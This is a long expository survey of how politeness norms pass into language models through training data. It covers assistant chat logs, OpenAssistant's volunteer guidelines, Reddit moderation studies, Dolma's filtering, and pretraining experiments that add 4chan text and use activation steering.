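The tools used to measure a norm in these corpora can bring in another community's norms. Singh and Rios scored the brands' empathy with a model trained on Reddit conversations, and defended this choice partly by calling empathy "a very universal thing". They read a small sample of tweets and found the scores reliable. But if communities differ in how a considerate person should respond to trouble, as the research on face suggests, a model trained on Reddit will give higher scores to the kind of sympathy that Reddit users recognise.

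### The comparison with American service staff

People often say that assistants sound like American service staff, but the open corpora give little sign that assistants learned this from service transcripts. If they had, one would expect such transcripts to make up a noticeable part of the training data. In the web crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, customer-support pages made up less than 1% of the text, and those were help pages, not dialogues. The Twitter support threads total roughly 37 million words, less than a thousandth of the Reddit text in Dolma. The developers of popular assistants could have bought private service logs, but they disclose too little about their data to tell.

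Whether the style is American is harder to test. Flemish staff also apologise, sympathise and sound cheerful, so these habits alone don't show that the style is American. Many conversations in the Twitter corpus are with Amazon and Apple, which are American companies, but the staff who reply may work or have grown up elsewhere. A fair test, which these four corpora can't provide, would apply the same set of labels to service staff in several countries and to the assistant's own replies.

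The resemblance more likely arises because the people who write an assistant's example replies get much the same instructions as service staff. Preference training may then strengthen the resemblance. Commercial developers mostly keep their instructions to writers private, but one large volunteer project published its own.

### Volunteers who wrote both sides

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote its training examples. One volunteer wrote an opening request, others wrote competing answers, and more volunteers continued from those answers, so each conversation branched like a Reddit thread. The collection has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and people submitted all but 8,576 of them.

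Under the guidelines, volunteers who played the assistant had to be polite, helpful, concise, friendly and careful about safety. Those who played the user had no strict standard of quality to meet, and the project encouraged them to send varied and challenging messages. A volunteer who typed "Wrong. It's 90." would have been playing the user reasonably well, while the volunteer who answered had to stay friendly. Customer service has the same unequal norm, but here it came from written instructions rather than experience in a call centre.

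The guidelines also told volunteers to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but not to turn down whole categories of request. Volunteers were to warn users about dangerous activities and explain the weaknesses of automated assistants. Kilcher and colleagues report that models trained on the conversations followed the guidelines very consistently. So the few people who write the instructions can have a disproportionate influence on an assistant's manners.

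Information about the volunteers comes from a survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform. About 2% of the contributors answered, giving 270 responses. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the survey was biased towards people who used Discord and were active when it was announced.

The survey is decent evidence that the project's active core consisted mostly of young men, but it can't establish the make-up of all 13,500 volunteers. Even an accurate survey of the volunteers would not quite show who wrote the text, because a small number of them produced a large part of it. The useful figure for studying manners would be the share of assistant replies that each group wrote.

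The mix of languages also depended on who heard about the project. English is the most common language because OpenAssistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and Spanish is second because prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted the project.

Volunteers earned points when other volunteers ranked their assistant replies highly, lost points when others voted the replies down, and competed on daily, weekly and monthly leaderboards. Anyone who wanted to climb the leaderboards had good reason to learn what the other volunteers considered a nice reply. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" that listed the contributors with the most complaints against them.

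Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the Falcon model only on the conversation threads that volunteers had ranked highest. The training was ordinary imitation, without a reward model, but it still depended on explicit feedback because the volunteers' rankings determined which replies the model imitated.

### Who uses the logged chatbots

Chat logs record requests from people who want something, unlike examples in which volunteers invent requests. For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through a page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to users who agreed to have their conversations published anonymously. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in about 76% of them and GPT-4 in the rest.

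IP addresses placed 21.6% of the users in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China, and between 3% and 4% each in the United Kingdom, Germany and France. This group is more international than those behind most English-language corpora, though people who hide their location would distort the figures somewhat.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations connected with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It has about as many users as WildChat but much less variety of language. The table shows the share of turns in four languages, as Zhao and colleagues measured it. The table also includes ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish.

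| Collection | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | Who wrote the helper's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | Volunteers |
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | ChatGPT |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | The models on the site |
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, compared 600 sampled LMSYS conversations with estimates of the languages internet users speak. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, against an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, against 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each, although their speakers together make up about 14% of internet users. Zahra and colleagues conclude that the site's rankings show what "English-speaking early adopters prefer".

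The imbalance in language is clear, but language is only a rough indicator of culture. Many people whose first language is not English write to chatbots in English, so the 76.3% surely overstates the share of users who follow British or American norms. The language labels alone are not enough to tell by how much.

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations involved writing fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users produced much of it. One of them asked for variations on the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. Many of the helper's words in a corpus like this therefore belong to fictional characters. Their rudeness or courtesy is weak evidence of how the assistant would treat a user, but a model trained on the text is exposed to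 all of it.

Zhao and colleagues found that automatic classifiers flagged about 10% of user turns in WildChat as toxic. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the turns that OpenAI's classifier flagged, so toxicity scores are a poor measure here of how often users insult the assistant. Open disagreement may be fairly rare in the logs, since about 59% of the conversations consist of one request and one reply, with no later turn in which the user could object to the answer.

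For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories, and collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. They argue that WildChat and LMSYS attract technical users because only certain people seek out an unusual website to talk to a chatbot. Their participants used the ordinary product, but all of them came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and many were students. About two-thirds were men, but the share varied by country, from 77% in India to a minority in Brazil.

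Personal matters made up between 55% and 64% of the conversations in each country. The proportion of conversations in which people shared feelings, statements or reflections grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Among 449 long-term users, this proportion rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, so the growth was not only due to newer users being more talkative.

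One of the researchers read 100 of these conversations from each country and found hardly any in which the user only expressed emotion. Users typically described their situation and then asked for something. One Nigerian user, for example, had paid a large sum to an online seller, heard nothing back, and wanted to know what to do. Telling the story before making the request follows a norm about how to ask for help, but the reviewers at Next IT would have marked much of that story for deletion.

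The histories also help in interpreting the LMSYS figures. Indian participants used English 89% of the time when asking ChatGPT to carry out a task and 69% of the time when sharing feelings or reflections, mostly because they brought up different topics. The exact percentages are uncertain because the language detector often misreads Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters. But a log can clearly be mostly English and still come from people in India, and a log of task requests will make those people look more English-speaking than they are.

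### How manners pass from one model to the next

It would be natural to assume that training on the Indian and Nigerian histories would make an assistant more Indian or Nigerian in its manners. For the most part it would not, because ChatGPT wrote all the replies. In supervised fine-tuning, developers commonly adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in H} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

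where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a conversation and $H$ contains only the positions in the helper's turns. The sum gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to each token the helper wrote. The user's tokens serve only as context, so the model gets no practice in producing them.

In WildChat, the requests come from people in Russia, China and the United States, and the replies come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Given enough of these conversations, a new model's training loss is lowest when it answers each request as the earlier model would have. Replacing one group of users with another would change the requests in the training data, but the new model would still learn its manners from the earlier models' replies.

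Users still have some influence. The earlier model may answer more formally in Russian than in English, or become apologetic when someone is angry, and the new model can learn these differences only if the log contains such conversations. With only one Hindi conversation in a sample of 600, a model will have few examples of how a helper behaves in Hindi and will probably rely on what it has learned in other languages. In pretraining, by contrast, a base model learns to predict both sides of any chat logs that end up on ordinary web pages, so it learns to imitate users too.

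The replies in a log also depend on when it was collected. In April and May 2023, classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's turns in WildChat than of the users' turns. The chatbot's share fell sharply after June. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June, so the change came largely from a company's decision about its product rather than from any community of users. A model trained only on the spring logs would learn to imitate a noticeably different helper than a model trained on the autumn logs.

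Training a model on the logs should also pass on the tastes of the raters who helped OpenAI train these models. This follows from how imitation works, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on the early WildChat logs and graded how well it answered questions, not how it treated people. The opposite case, in which people wrote the replies, offers an anecdotal hint. Kilcher and colleagues mention that users found the OpenAssistant models less robotic and more human-sounding than commercial ones.

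Copying can also make a norm more uniform with each generation. In the invented example of two communities, people soften 76% of their criticism, and a model that learns from them perfectly softens 91% when it runs at temperature 0.5. Suppose users chat with that model and a developer trains a second model on the logs. The second model starts from 91%, and at the same temperature it softens

$$\frac{0.91^2}{0.91^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.99$$

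of its criticism. Blunt criticism has gone from about a quarter of what people wrote to 1% of what the second model writes.

In their review of ways to collect service dialogues, Labat and colleagues say that text from language models contains too much of what was already likely and too little of what was rare, and that models that keep training on such text gradually lose the rare cases. Developers slow this loss by mixing chat logs with plenty of human text, and they can also filter for variety.

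## Studies of moderated platforms: which behaviour leaves the record

The human text that developers mix with chat logs has gaps too, because forum moderators delete comments, and a model can't imitate a comment that was deleted before anyone collected the data. But Reddit moderators removed only about one in twenty of the comments that broke the site's most widely shared norms in 2016–17, and about one in ten in late 2020. Most of the comments they remove aren't offensive. Corpus developers can then discard far more than moderators do, through rules about length, votes and banned communities.

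These findings come from studies of people and their comments, not of language models. They show which behaviour stayed in the record for a model to imitate, but not whether a model imitates it.

### Eight norms that most of Reddit enforces

When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, the site replaces its text with the word "removed", and the public can no longer read the original. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues therefore copied comments as people posted them and checked each one again a day later. Between May 2016 and March 2017 they found 4.6 million removed comments. They set aside about a million replies to removed comments, because moderators who remove a comment often remove all the replies beneath it. They also dropped subreddits that were not mainly in English or had few removals. That left about 2.8 million removed comments from 100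 subreddits.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed them, for example whether the moderators of r/science would have removed a comment from r/nba.

If nearly all the classifiers predicted removal, the researchers took the comment to violate a macro norm, a rule that moderators enforce across nearly all communities of a platform. The original paper sets the bar at 96 of the 100 classifiers. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, which accompanies the public release of the data, set it at 85. Both papers list the same eight norms, which three people named after software had sorted the comments into ten topics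 and they had read ten comments from each. Moderators of most of these subreddits remove:

1. misogynistic slurs
2. political views about Donald Trump that clash with the subreddit's own
3. racist or homophobic hate speech
4. verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
5. links to pornography
6. personal attacks
7. abuse and criticism of moderators
8. name-calling, or telling people that they are too sensitive.

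The norm about Trump is unusual because it depends on the subreddit. Moderators remove comments supporting Trump in some subreddits and comments opposing him in others. Chandrasekharan and colleagues think moderators do this because such comments derail discussions, not because everyone finds them abhorrent.

The norm about moderators affects how people may object to a rule. Most of the comments in this group came from members who were unhappy about a removal or wanted moderation to be more open. One member wrote "lets see if this gets deleted" and then swore at the moderators of r/news. Without such comments, a thread's rules look more widely accepted than they were.

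The method is better at finding some norms than others. Like the DCLM filter, the classifiers work from words and short phrases, so they can easily learn to recognise slurs but would probably miss condescension expressed in ordinary words. They also can't detect a norm that nobody breaks, since it produces no removals.

### Local norms, some of them against politeness

Chandrasekharan and colleagues then grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. They found six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits, and four subreddits that resembled no others. They identified 21 norms shared within groups (meso norms) and 15 specific to single subreddits (micro norms). The table lists some of these norms that concern how people talk to each other.

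| What moderators appear to remove | Where |
|---|---|
| Comments that only say thanks | 18 subreddits, including r/explainlikeimfive and r/worldnews, and a group of three that includes r/videos |
| Jokes and small talk | 22 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians |
| Disagreement with other people's opinions | 43 subreddits, including r/politics, r/nba and r/depression, and six that are mostly about games |
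| Too much hedging | The same 43 subreddits |
| Acknowledging a good point | Four subreddits, including r/nosleep |
| Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants | r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool |
| Comments that only agree | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |
| Arguing with earlier posters, or sounding unsure of one's own position | r/creepyPMs |

Thanking someone attends to their positive face, but it is clutter for everyone else reading a busy thread. A norm against comments that only say thanks is therefore reasonable on a large forum, but it would be strange in a two-person conversation like the ones an assistant has. The norm also seems to apply on r/explainlikeimfive, the source of half the DCLM filter's good examples, though few such comments would have been among its top-voted answers anyway.

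The entries on disagreement and hedging are less convincing. One removed comment starts by assuring the other person that the writer sees where they are coming from, and another suggests "maybe that is how you interpreted it". Brown and Levinson would expect a considerate person to disagree this way, and it is hard to believe that the moderators of r/nba object to it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not see the surrounding conversations, so the moderators may have been reacting to something else in the thread. The researchers could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. But moderators somewhere on Reddit had removed every comment they read, so moderation does delete some tactful disagreement, whatever the reason.

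Most of the norms the study found do not appear in the subreddits' written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, for example, removed comments that cited Wikipedia although no rule forbade it. Auditing a corpus by reading its forums' rules would therefore miss much of what moderators enforce.

### How much rule-breaking stays up

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* how many comments violate the eight macro norms but stay up. They trained new classifiers for the 97 subreddits that still existed and flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers predicted removal. Trained readers checked a sample of the flagged comments and found that only about one in five violated a norm. Park and colleagues estimated the total using this rate and the rate of violations that the classifiers missed. They also widened two norms,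 so that the one about Trump covers inflammatory political claims in general and the one about hate speech includes religious bigotry.

| | May 2016 to March 2017 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining comments that violate a macro norm (95% confidence interval) | 6.25% (5.36–7.13%) | 4.28% (2.50–6.26%) |
| Violations that moderators removed | 4.86% | 10.54% |
| Personal attacks, as a share of remaining violations | 49% | 62% |
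| Inflammatory political claims, as a share of remaining violations | 30% | 14% |

By these figures, removal barely changes how much abuse the record contains. If moderators had left every violation up, the share would have been about 6.5% instead of 6.25% in the first period, and about 4.8% instead of 4.3% in the second. In the invented example of two communities, if moderators deleted a tenth of B's blunt criticism instead of half, the deletions would raise the softened share of the corpus by only one percentage point. A base model's Reddit training data will therefore include many personal attacks, unless its developers removed them.

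Moderators enforced some norms much more strictly than others. In 2016–17 they removed 35% of pornographic links and 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, but only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar comments. The 26% figure is uncertain because comments abusing or criticising moderators are rare, making up less than 1% of the violations that stayed up.

About 1% of the remaining comments on r/AskHistorians and r/science violated a macro norm, compared with 14% on r/politics. Subreddits with more moderators per comment tended to have fewer violations. So a developer's choice of subreddits matters, probably more than whether moderators got to a particular comment in time.

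The fall between the two periods may not mean Reddit as a whole became more civil, because Park and colleagues followed the same subreddits throughout and troublemakers could have moved to newer ones. Some communities also tolerate comments that the researchers counted as violations. The readers who made the final judgments all lived in the United States, so the estimates reflect what Americans consider a personal attack.

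Both studies cover only large subreddits. Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, looked at 107,006 subreddits with from ten to over ten million active users. Comments and removals both grew slightly faster than the number of users, so a subreddit with ten times as many users had around 13 to 15 times as many of each. Moderators of small subreddits therefore seem to remove roughly the same share of comments, on average, as moderators of large ones.

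### German, French and Spanish communities

Chandrasekharan and colleagues left out 18 subreddits that were mainly in languages other than English. In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) collected 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits over three weeks and checked which ones moderators removed. They trained classifiers on removals from 48 English-language subreddits and tested them on German, French and Spanish ones, such as r/de, r/france and r/argentina. One version used a multilingual model, and another translated each comment into English first.

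The last two columns of the table give the percentage chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen removed comment as more removable than a randomly chosen comment that stayed up, where random guessing would give 50.

| Test language | Comments | Removed | Multilingual model | English model, with translation where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74,893 | 1.85% | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| German | 177,046 | 0.86% | 69.4 | 71.2 |
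| Spanish | 95,586 | 0.66% | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| French | 49,780 | 0.23% | 64.3 | 71.6 |

The English-trained classifiers performed about the same in English and the other languages, but not very well in any of them. The French scores are unreliable because they depend on only about 115 removed comments. The results fit the idea that these communities share a core of norms, but they leave most removals unexplained in every language.

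Removal records are also a poor guide to politeness in particular languages. A German speaker who addresses a stranger with the familiar "du" where others expect the formal "Sie" may cause offence, but both words become "you" in English. A classifier trained only on English removals would not have learned to treat this choice as a violation. The lower removal rates in French and German don't show that speakers of those languages behave better, since their moderators may be less active.

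Ye and colleagues also labelled 1,238 comments by hand, and found that 72% of the removed ones were not offensive, compared with 80% of the ones that stayed up. Many of the inoffensive removed comments criticised the subreddit or disagreed with its aims. For example, moderators of r/halo, a forum about a video game, removed a comment from someone disappointed with a Halo-themed console. Toxicity scores would therefore miss most of what moderators remove, including complaints from dissatisfied customers.

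### How removal changes the next comment

Moderation can also affect a corpus by changing what people write afterwards. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied this on ChangeMyView, a subreddit with a reputation for civility where people post an opinion and others try to change their minds. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, some for hostility and others for offering only a joke or failing to challenge the original post. Anyone who has three comments removed within six months gets a temporary ban.

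People who break a rule in anger may calm down whether or not a moderator steps in, so comparing their behaviour before and after a removal doesn't show that the removal changed it. Because moderators take time to act, some users post again before their rule-breaking comment is removed. Srinivasan and colleagues compared that later comment with the user's first comment after the removal. They then matched each user with another whose rule-breaking comment stayed up slightly longer. If only the first user's behaviour improves when their comment is removed, the passing of time can't explain the improvement.

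Removing a comment made the user's next one less likely to break a rule, both in the same thread (1,139 matched pairs) and in other threads (775 pairs). Srinivasan and colleagues found no evidence that removal reduced swearing. In a separate analysis, people swore less after a removal, but that could be because they had calmed down. Removal therefore seems to have taught people to follow ChangeMyView's rules without making their language milder.

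People whose comments moderators removed were also somewhat more likely than other members to leave the subreddit, so the record may lack their later comments too. These results cover only one comment after each removal, by fairly active users of an unusually well-run forum. On other forums, removal might work less well or make people angrier.

When ChangeMyView's moderators remove a comment, they usually post a public reply that gives the reason and explains how to appeal. A model could learn the rule from these replies even though the offending comment is missing, which makes them an exception to the silent sanctions that Wynn and colleagues describe.

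### What reaches Dolma

Dolma's Reddit comments come from the Pushshift archive, so which comments it contains depends partly on when Pushshift copied each one. Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* that Pushshift has collected Reddit data since 2015 and also holds older posts going back to the site's beginnings. It must have copied most of the older posts long after moderators had dealt with them. It could have copied newer posts before moderators removed them, since about 40% of removals on ChangeMyView took more than two hours.

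Pushshift did not reliably preserve the text of removed comments. According to *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), Pushshift missed anything that moderation bots removed instantly and returned only the "removed" marker for comments that human moderators removed later. Srinivasan and colleagues had to ask ChangeMyView's moderators for the original text. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of data on moderation, leaves out removed Reddit posts because they are not accessible.

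Dolma excludes anything that moderators removed or that the author deleted or labelled as unsuitable for people under 18, so most removed comments are probably missing from the corpus. But if Pushshift copied a comment before its removal and never updated the copy, the copy would not be marked as removed and could be in the corpus.

The rule on votes also lets a subreddit's members decide what a model is trained on, since a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Soldaini and colleagues chose a minimum score of three partly because low scores are more common in emotionally charged exchanges and deep inside threads. An argument might end in these late replies, with one person conceding or apologising, but many would be excluded because few readers are left to vote on them. The rule is less effective against rudeness than one might expect. In 2016–17, comments that violated macro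 norms had an average score of 7.3, against 10.3 for comments overall, and received about as many replies. A few very popular comments can raise an average, so these figures don't show how many violations scored below three.

Soldaini and colleagues also excluded 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that had a lot of adult content, including any with more than 10% of posts labelled "not safe for work". Excluding a whole community removes both its abuse and its ordinary conversation, such as members welcoming newcomers or settling arguments.

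Together, Dolma's filters exclude far more Reddit content than moderators do. Pushshift held about 6.25 billion posts and comments by April 2019, four years before Dolma's cut-off, and Dolma's 377 million Reddit documents equal about 6% of that total. Moderators removed less than 2% of comments in the English-language subreddits that Ye and colleagues studied.

### Banned communities and weakly moderated sites

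Communities that Reddit acts against can continue elsewhere on the web. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) covers r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members moved to their own websites. In the first 120 days after Reddit's action, the researchers collected over 2.5 million posts from thedonald.win and over 400,000 from incels.co. A developer who excludes banned subreddits could still pick up such conversations from a general web crawl, unless another filter removes them.

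Sites with little moderation, such as the anonymous message board 4chan and the social network Gab, should preserve more of what people wrote, including insults and the replies to them, although 4chan deletes old threads as new ones replace them. People choose these sites partly for their looser rules, so the text doesn't show how people would talk on Reddit without moderators. Chandrasekharan and colleagues mention /b/, a 4chan board where members may celebrate behaviour that other communities consider harmful. Training a model on 4chan text, as some experiments have done, would therefore expose it to different norms as well as more rudeness.

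A community that breaks a platform's rules can still strictly enforce its own. Of the 100 subreddits that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied, r/The_Donald had the most removed comments, at 184,168. It was a busy forum, so its moderators may not have removed an unusually large share. But the conversations that stayed up had still been moderated, under norms that Reddit as a whole did not share.

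## Experiments that train models on cleaner and on more toxic text

To test whether a model imitates the rudeness that moderators leave in place, researchers have to train several models that differ only in their training text. These experiments show that a base model trained on more toxic text writes more toxic text. But its toxicity is easier to remove later, and in one experiment ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations eliminated the difference in toxicity. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of moderation.

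### Adding 4chan to filtered web text

The most useful results come from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained small Olmo models of about a billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages that its developers had filtered to remove low-quality and toxic text. They then added posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, varying the proportion from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so no model could do worse just because it was trained on less ordinary text. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points.

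To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains hostile and harmless statements about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that GPT-2, an older model, tends to complete with toxic text. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

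When 4chan made up 10% of the training text, the models' toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity kept rising until 4chan made up 20% of the text. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, the models scored 31.2% without 4chan and 32.8% with 20% of it.

### Finding toxicity inside a model and pushing against it

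As a model processes text, each of its components produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. For activations $x$, it computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts "toxic" if the result is positive. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on texts that people have labelled, then test the probe on other labelled texts. If it does well, the component's activations for toxic and harmless text differ along a single direction.

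Li and colleagues fitted a probe to each of each model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone. Heads with unusually accurate probes also became more common, which matters more because steering relies on those heads.

Activation steering changes the model's activations while it writes. In simplified form, the program replaces $x$ with

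$$x' = x - \alpha v,$$

where $v$ points in the direction of toxicity and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Li and colleagues applied this to the 30 most accurate heads. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a finished assistant with directions from an early checkpoint, the one for flattery raised its flattery score by about 16 points, but the one for "evil" had no clear effect.

It may seem odd that reading 4chan would make a model easier to steer away from toxicity. The explanation that Li and colleagues offer is crowding. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure how entangled a concept $i$ is by its largest overlap with any other concept,

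$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ has length one. In a toy model with twelve patterns and only four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as they became more common. If a model has read few insults, its direction for toxicity may overlap with something useful, and pushing against one then damages the other.

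The directions capture more than tone, though. In the model trained with 4chan text, the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction include "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jews". The model has partly learned which groups people abuse, so steering could also make it avoid mentioning those groups.

The table compares the models with and without 4chan text after different treatments. Lower scores mean less toxic text.

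| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, with 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
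| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

With any of these treatments, the model trained partly on 4chan was less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. It rose at higher proportions but stayed below the level of the C4-only model.

Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity measures this as roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For the model with 10% 4chan text, the strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also raised perplexity from about 14 to about 25. A fairer comparison is between treatments that do similar damage to prediction. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still has a clear advantage, because weak steering makes it less toxic than strong steering makes the other model, and does less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage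 almost disappears once the steering is strong enough to do noticeable damage.

The supervised fine-tuning row is the most relevant to imitation. Before fine-tuning, the 4chan model scored eight points higher on ToxiGen than the comparison model. Afterwards it scored slightly lower, by a margin that could be chance with so few training runs. The example conversations, many of them written by GPT-4, had overridden what the model picked up from 4chan, at least by this classifier's measure. Prompting, steering and training on ranked replies all gave the 4chan model a clearer advantage than fine-tuning did.

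Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found a drawback to very clean text. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe. The others also trained on harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, and on invented exchanges in which a harmful request gets a reasoned refusal. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful prompts. The models that trained on refusals from early in pretraining were also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Examples of refusals may therefore help a model learn which requests it doesn't need to refuse.

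Models can infer harmful information even from entirely harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a set of drugs and side effects and found that a model could often work out how to poison someone from descriptions of what the drugs do.

### Recognising an insult without learning to use it

A model can train on toxic text without learning to generate it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) repeated the last four billion tokens of an Olmo model's pretraining, but replaced some of the documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. A classifier then scored each sentence, because even a toxic post usually contains harmless sentences.

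Wang and colleagues included toxic sentences in the model's context but did not train it to produce them, which is how supervised fine-tuning treats the user's turns. The model still has to process some of an insult's meaning to predict a calm sentence that follows it.

The model trained to predict all the Reddit text wrote the most toxic continuations. The model that read the toxic sentences without being trained to predict them wrote less toxic continuations and was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. It kept both advantages after fine-tuning on 150,000 example conversations. This suggests that a model could learn to understand a blunt forum without becoming blunt, although the experiment tested only toxicity.

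Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for predicting the most toxic words. This also worked, but the model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments than the one that was simply not trained to predict toxic sentences. Training a model against a community's insults may therefore also make it worse at predicting how that community normally talks.

### What toxicity scores miss

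These experiments do not directly test moderation. C4 is a broad sample of web pages, not a moderated forum, and the 4chan text consists of anonymous arguments on a political board. Adding 4chan text therefore adds slang, politics, short replies and the board's own norms as well as the effects of weak moderation, and any of these could affect the results.

A toxicity score is also one classifier's judgement of a text. Ye and colleagues found that most of the comments Reddit moderators remove aren't offensive. The three replies to the user who insists on 90 days would presumably all get low toxicity scores, even though they follow quite different norms. The models Li and colleagues built, with a billion parameters and so little training, would also struggle to hold the kind of conversation in which manners matter.

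How models respond to other speakers is better evidence about norms, because it concerns a conversational habit and not just rude words. *Just Say No* (2021) reports that Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of inoffensive ones, and that dialogue models trained on Reddit threads also agreed more often with offensive comments. The paper suggests that users who disagree with an offensive comment may not answer it. If so, people were expressing disapproval by staying silent, and the models learned only from those who replied. The models are old, and the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

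Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts each community's language. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained six one-billion-parameter models on different corpora, including C4 and Dolma. Their benchmark, Paloma, tests models on 546 kinds of text, among them 100 subreddits, 4chan and Gab.

The models predicted 4chan text better than Gab text largely because the 4chan texts were long threads, which give a model more context, and the Gab texts were short posts. Low perplexity on 4chan therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has absorbed 4chan's way of talking. Comparing several models on the same community avoids the problem of text length. But the correlations that Magnusson and colleagues published suggest that the six models ranked in the same order on 4chan text as on ordinary text from Dolma, so a model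 that predicts 4chan well may just be good at predicting text in general.

### The comparison nobody has made

A fair test of moderation's effect on models would use two versions of the same forum threads, one as moderators left them and one with the removed comments restored. Researchers would train several models on each version, using the same number of tokens and the same fine-tuning afterwards. They would then have a user bluntly contradict each model and check whether it backs down, apologises, jokes or ignores the objection.

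The difference might be hard to detect because moderators remove so few comments. A third corpus, in which removed comments make up half the text, would make any effect easier to see, although no real forum has such a high proportion of them.

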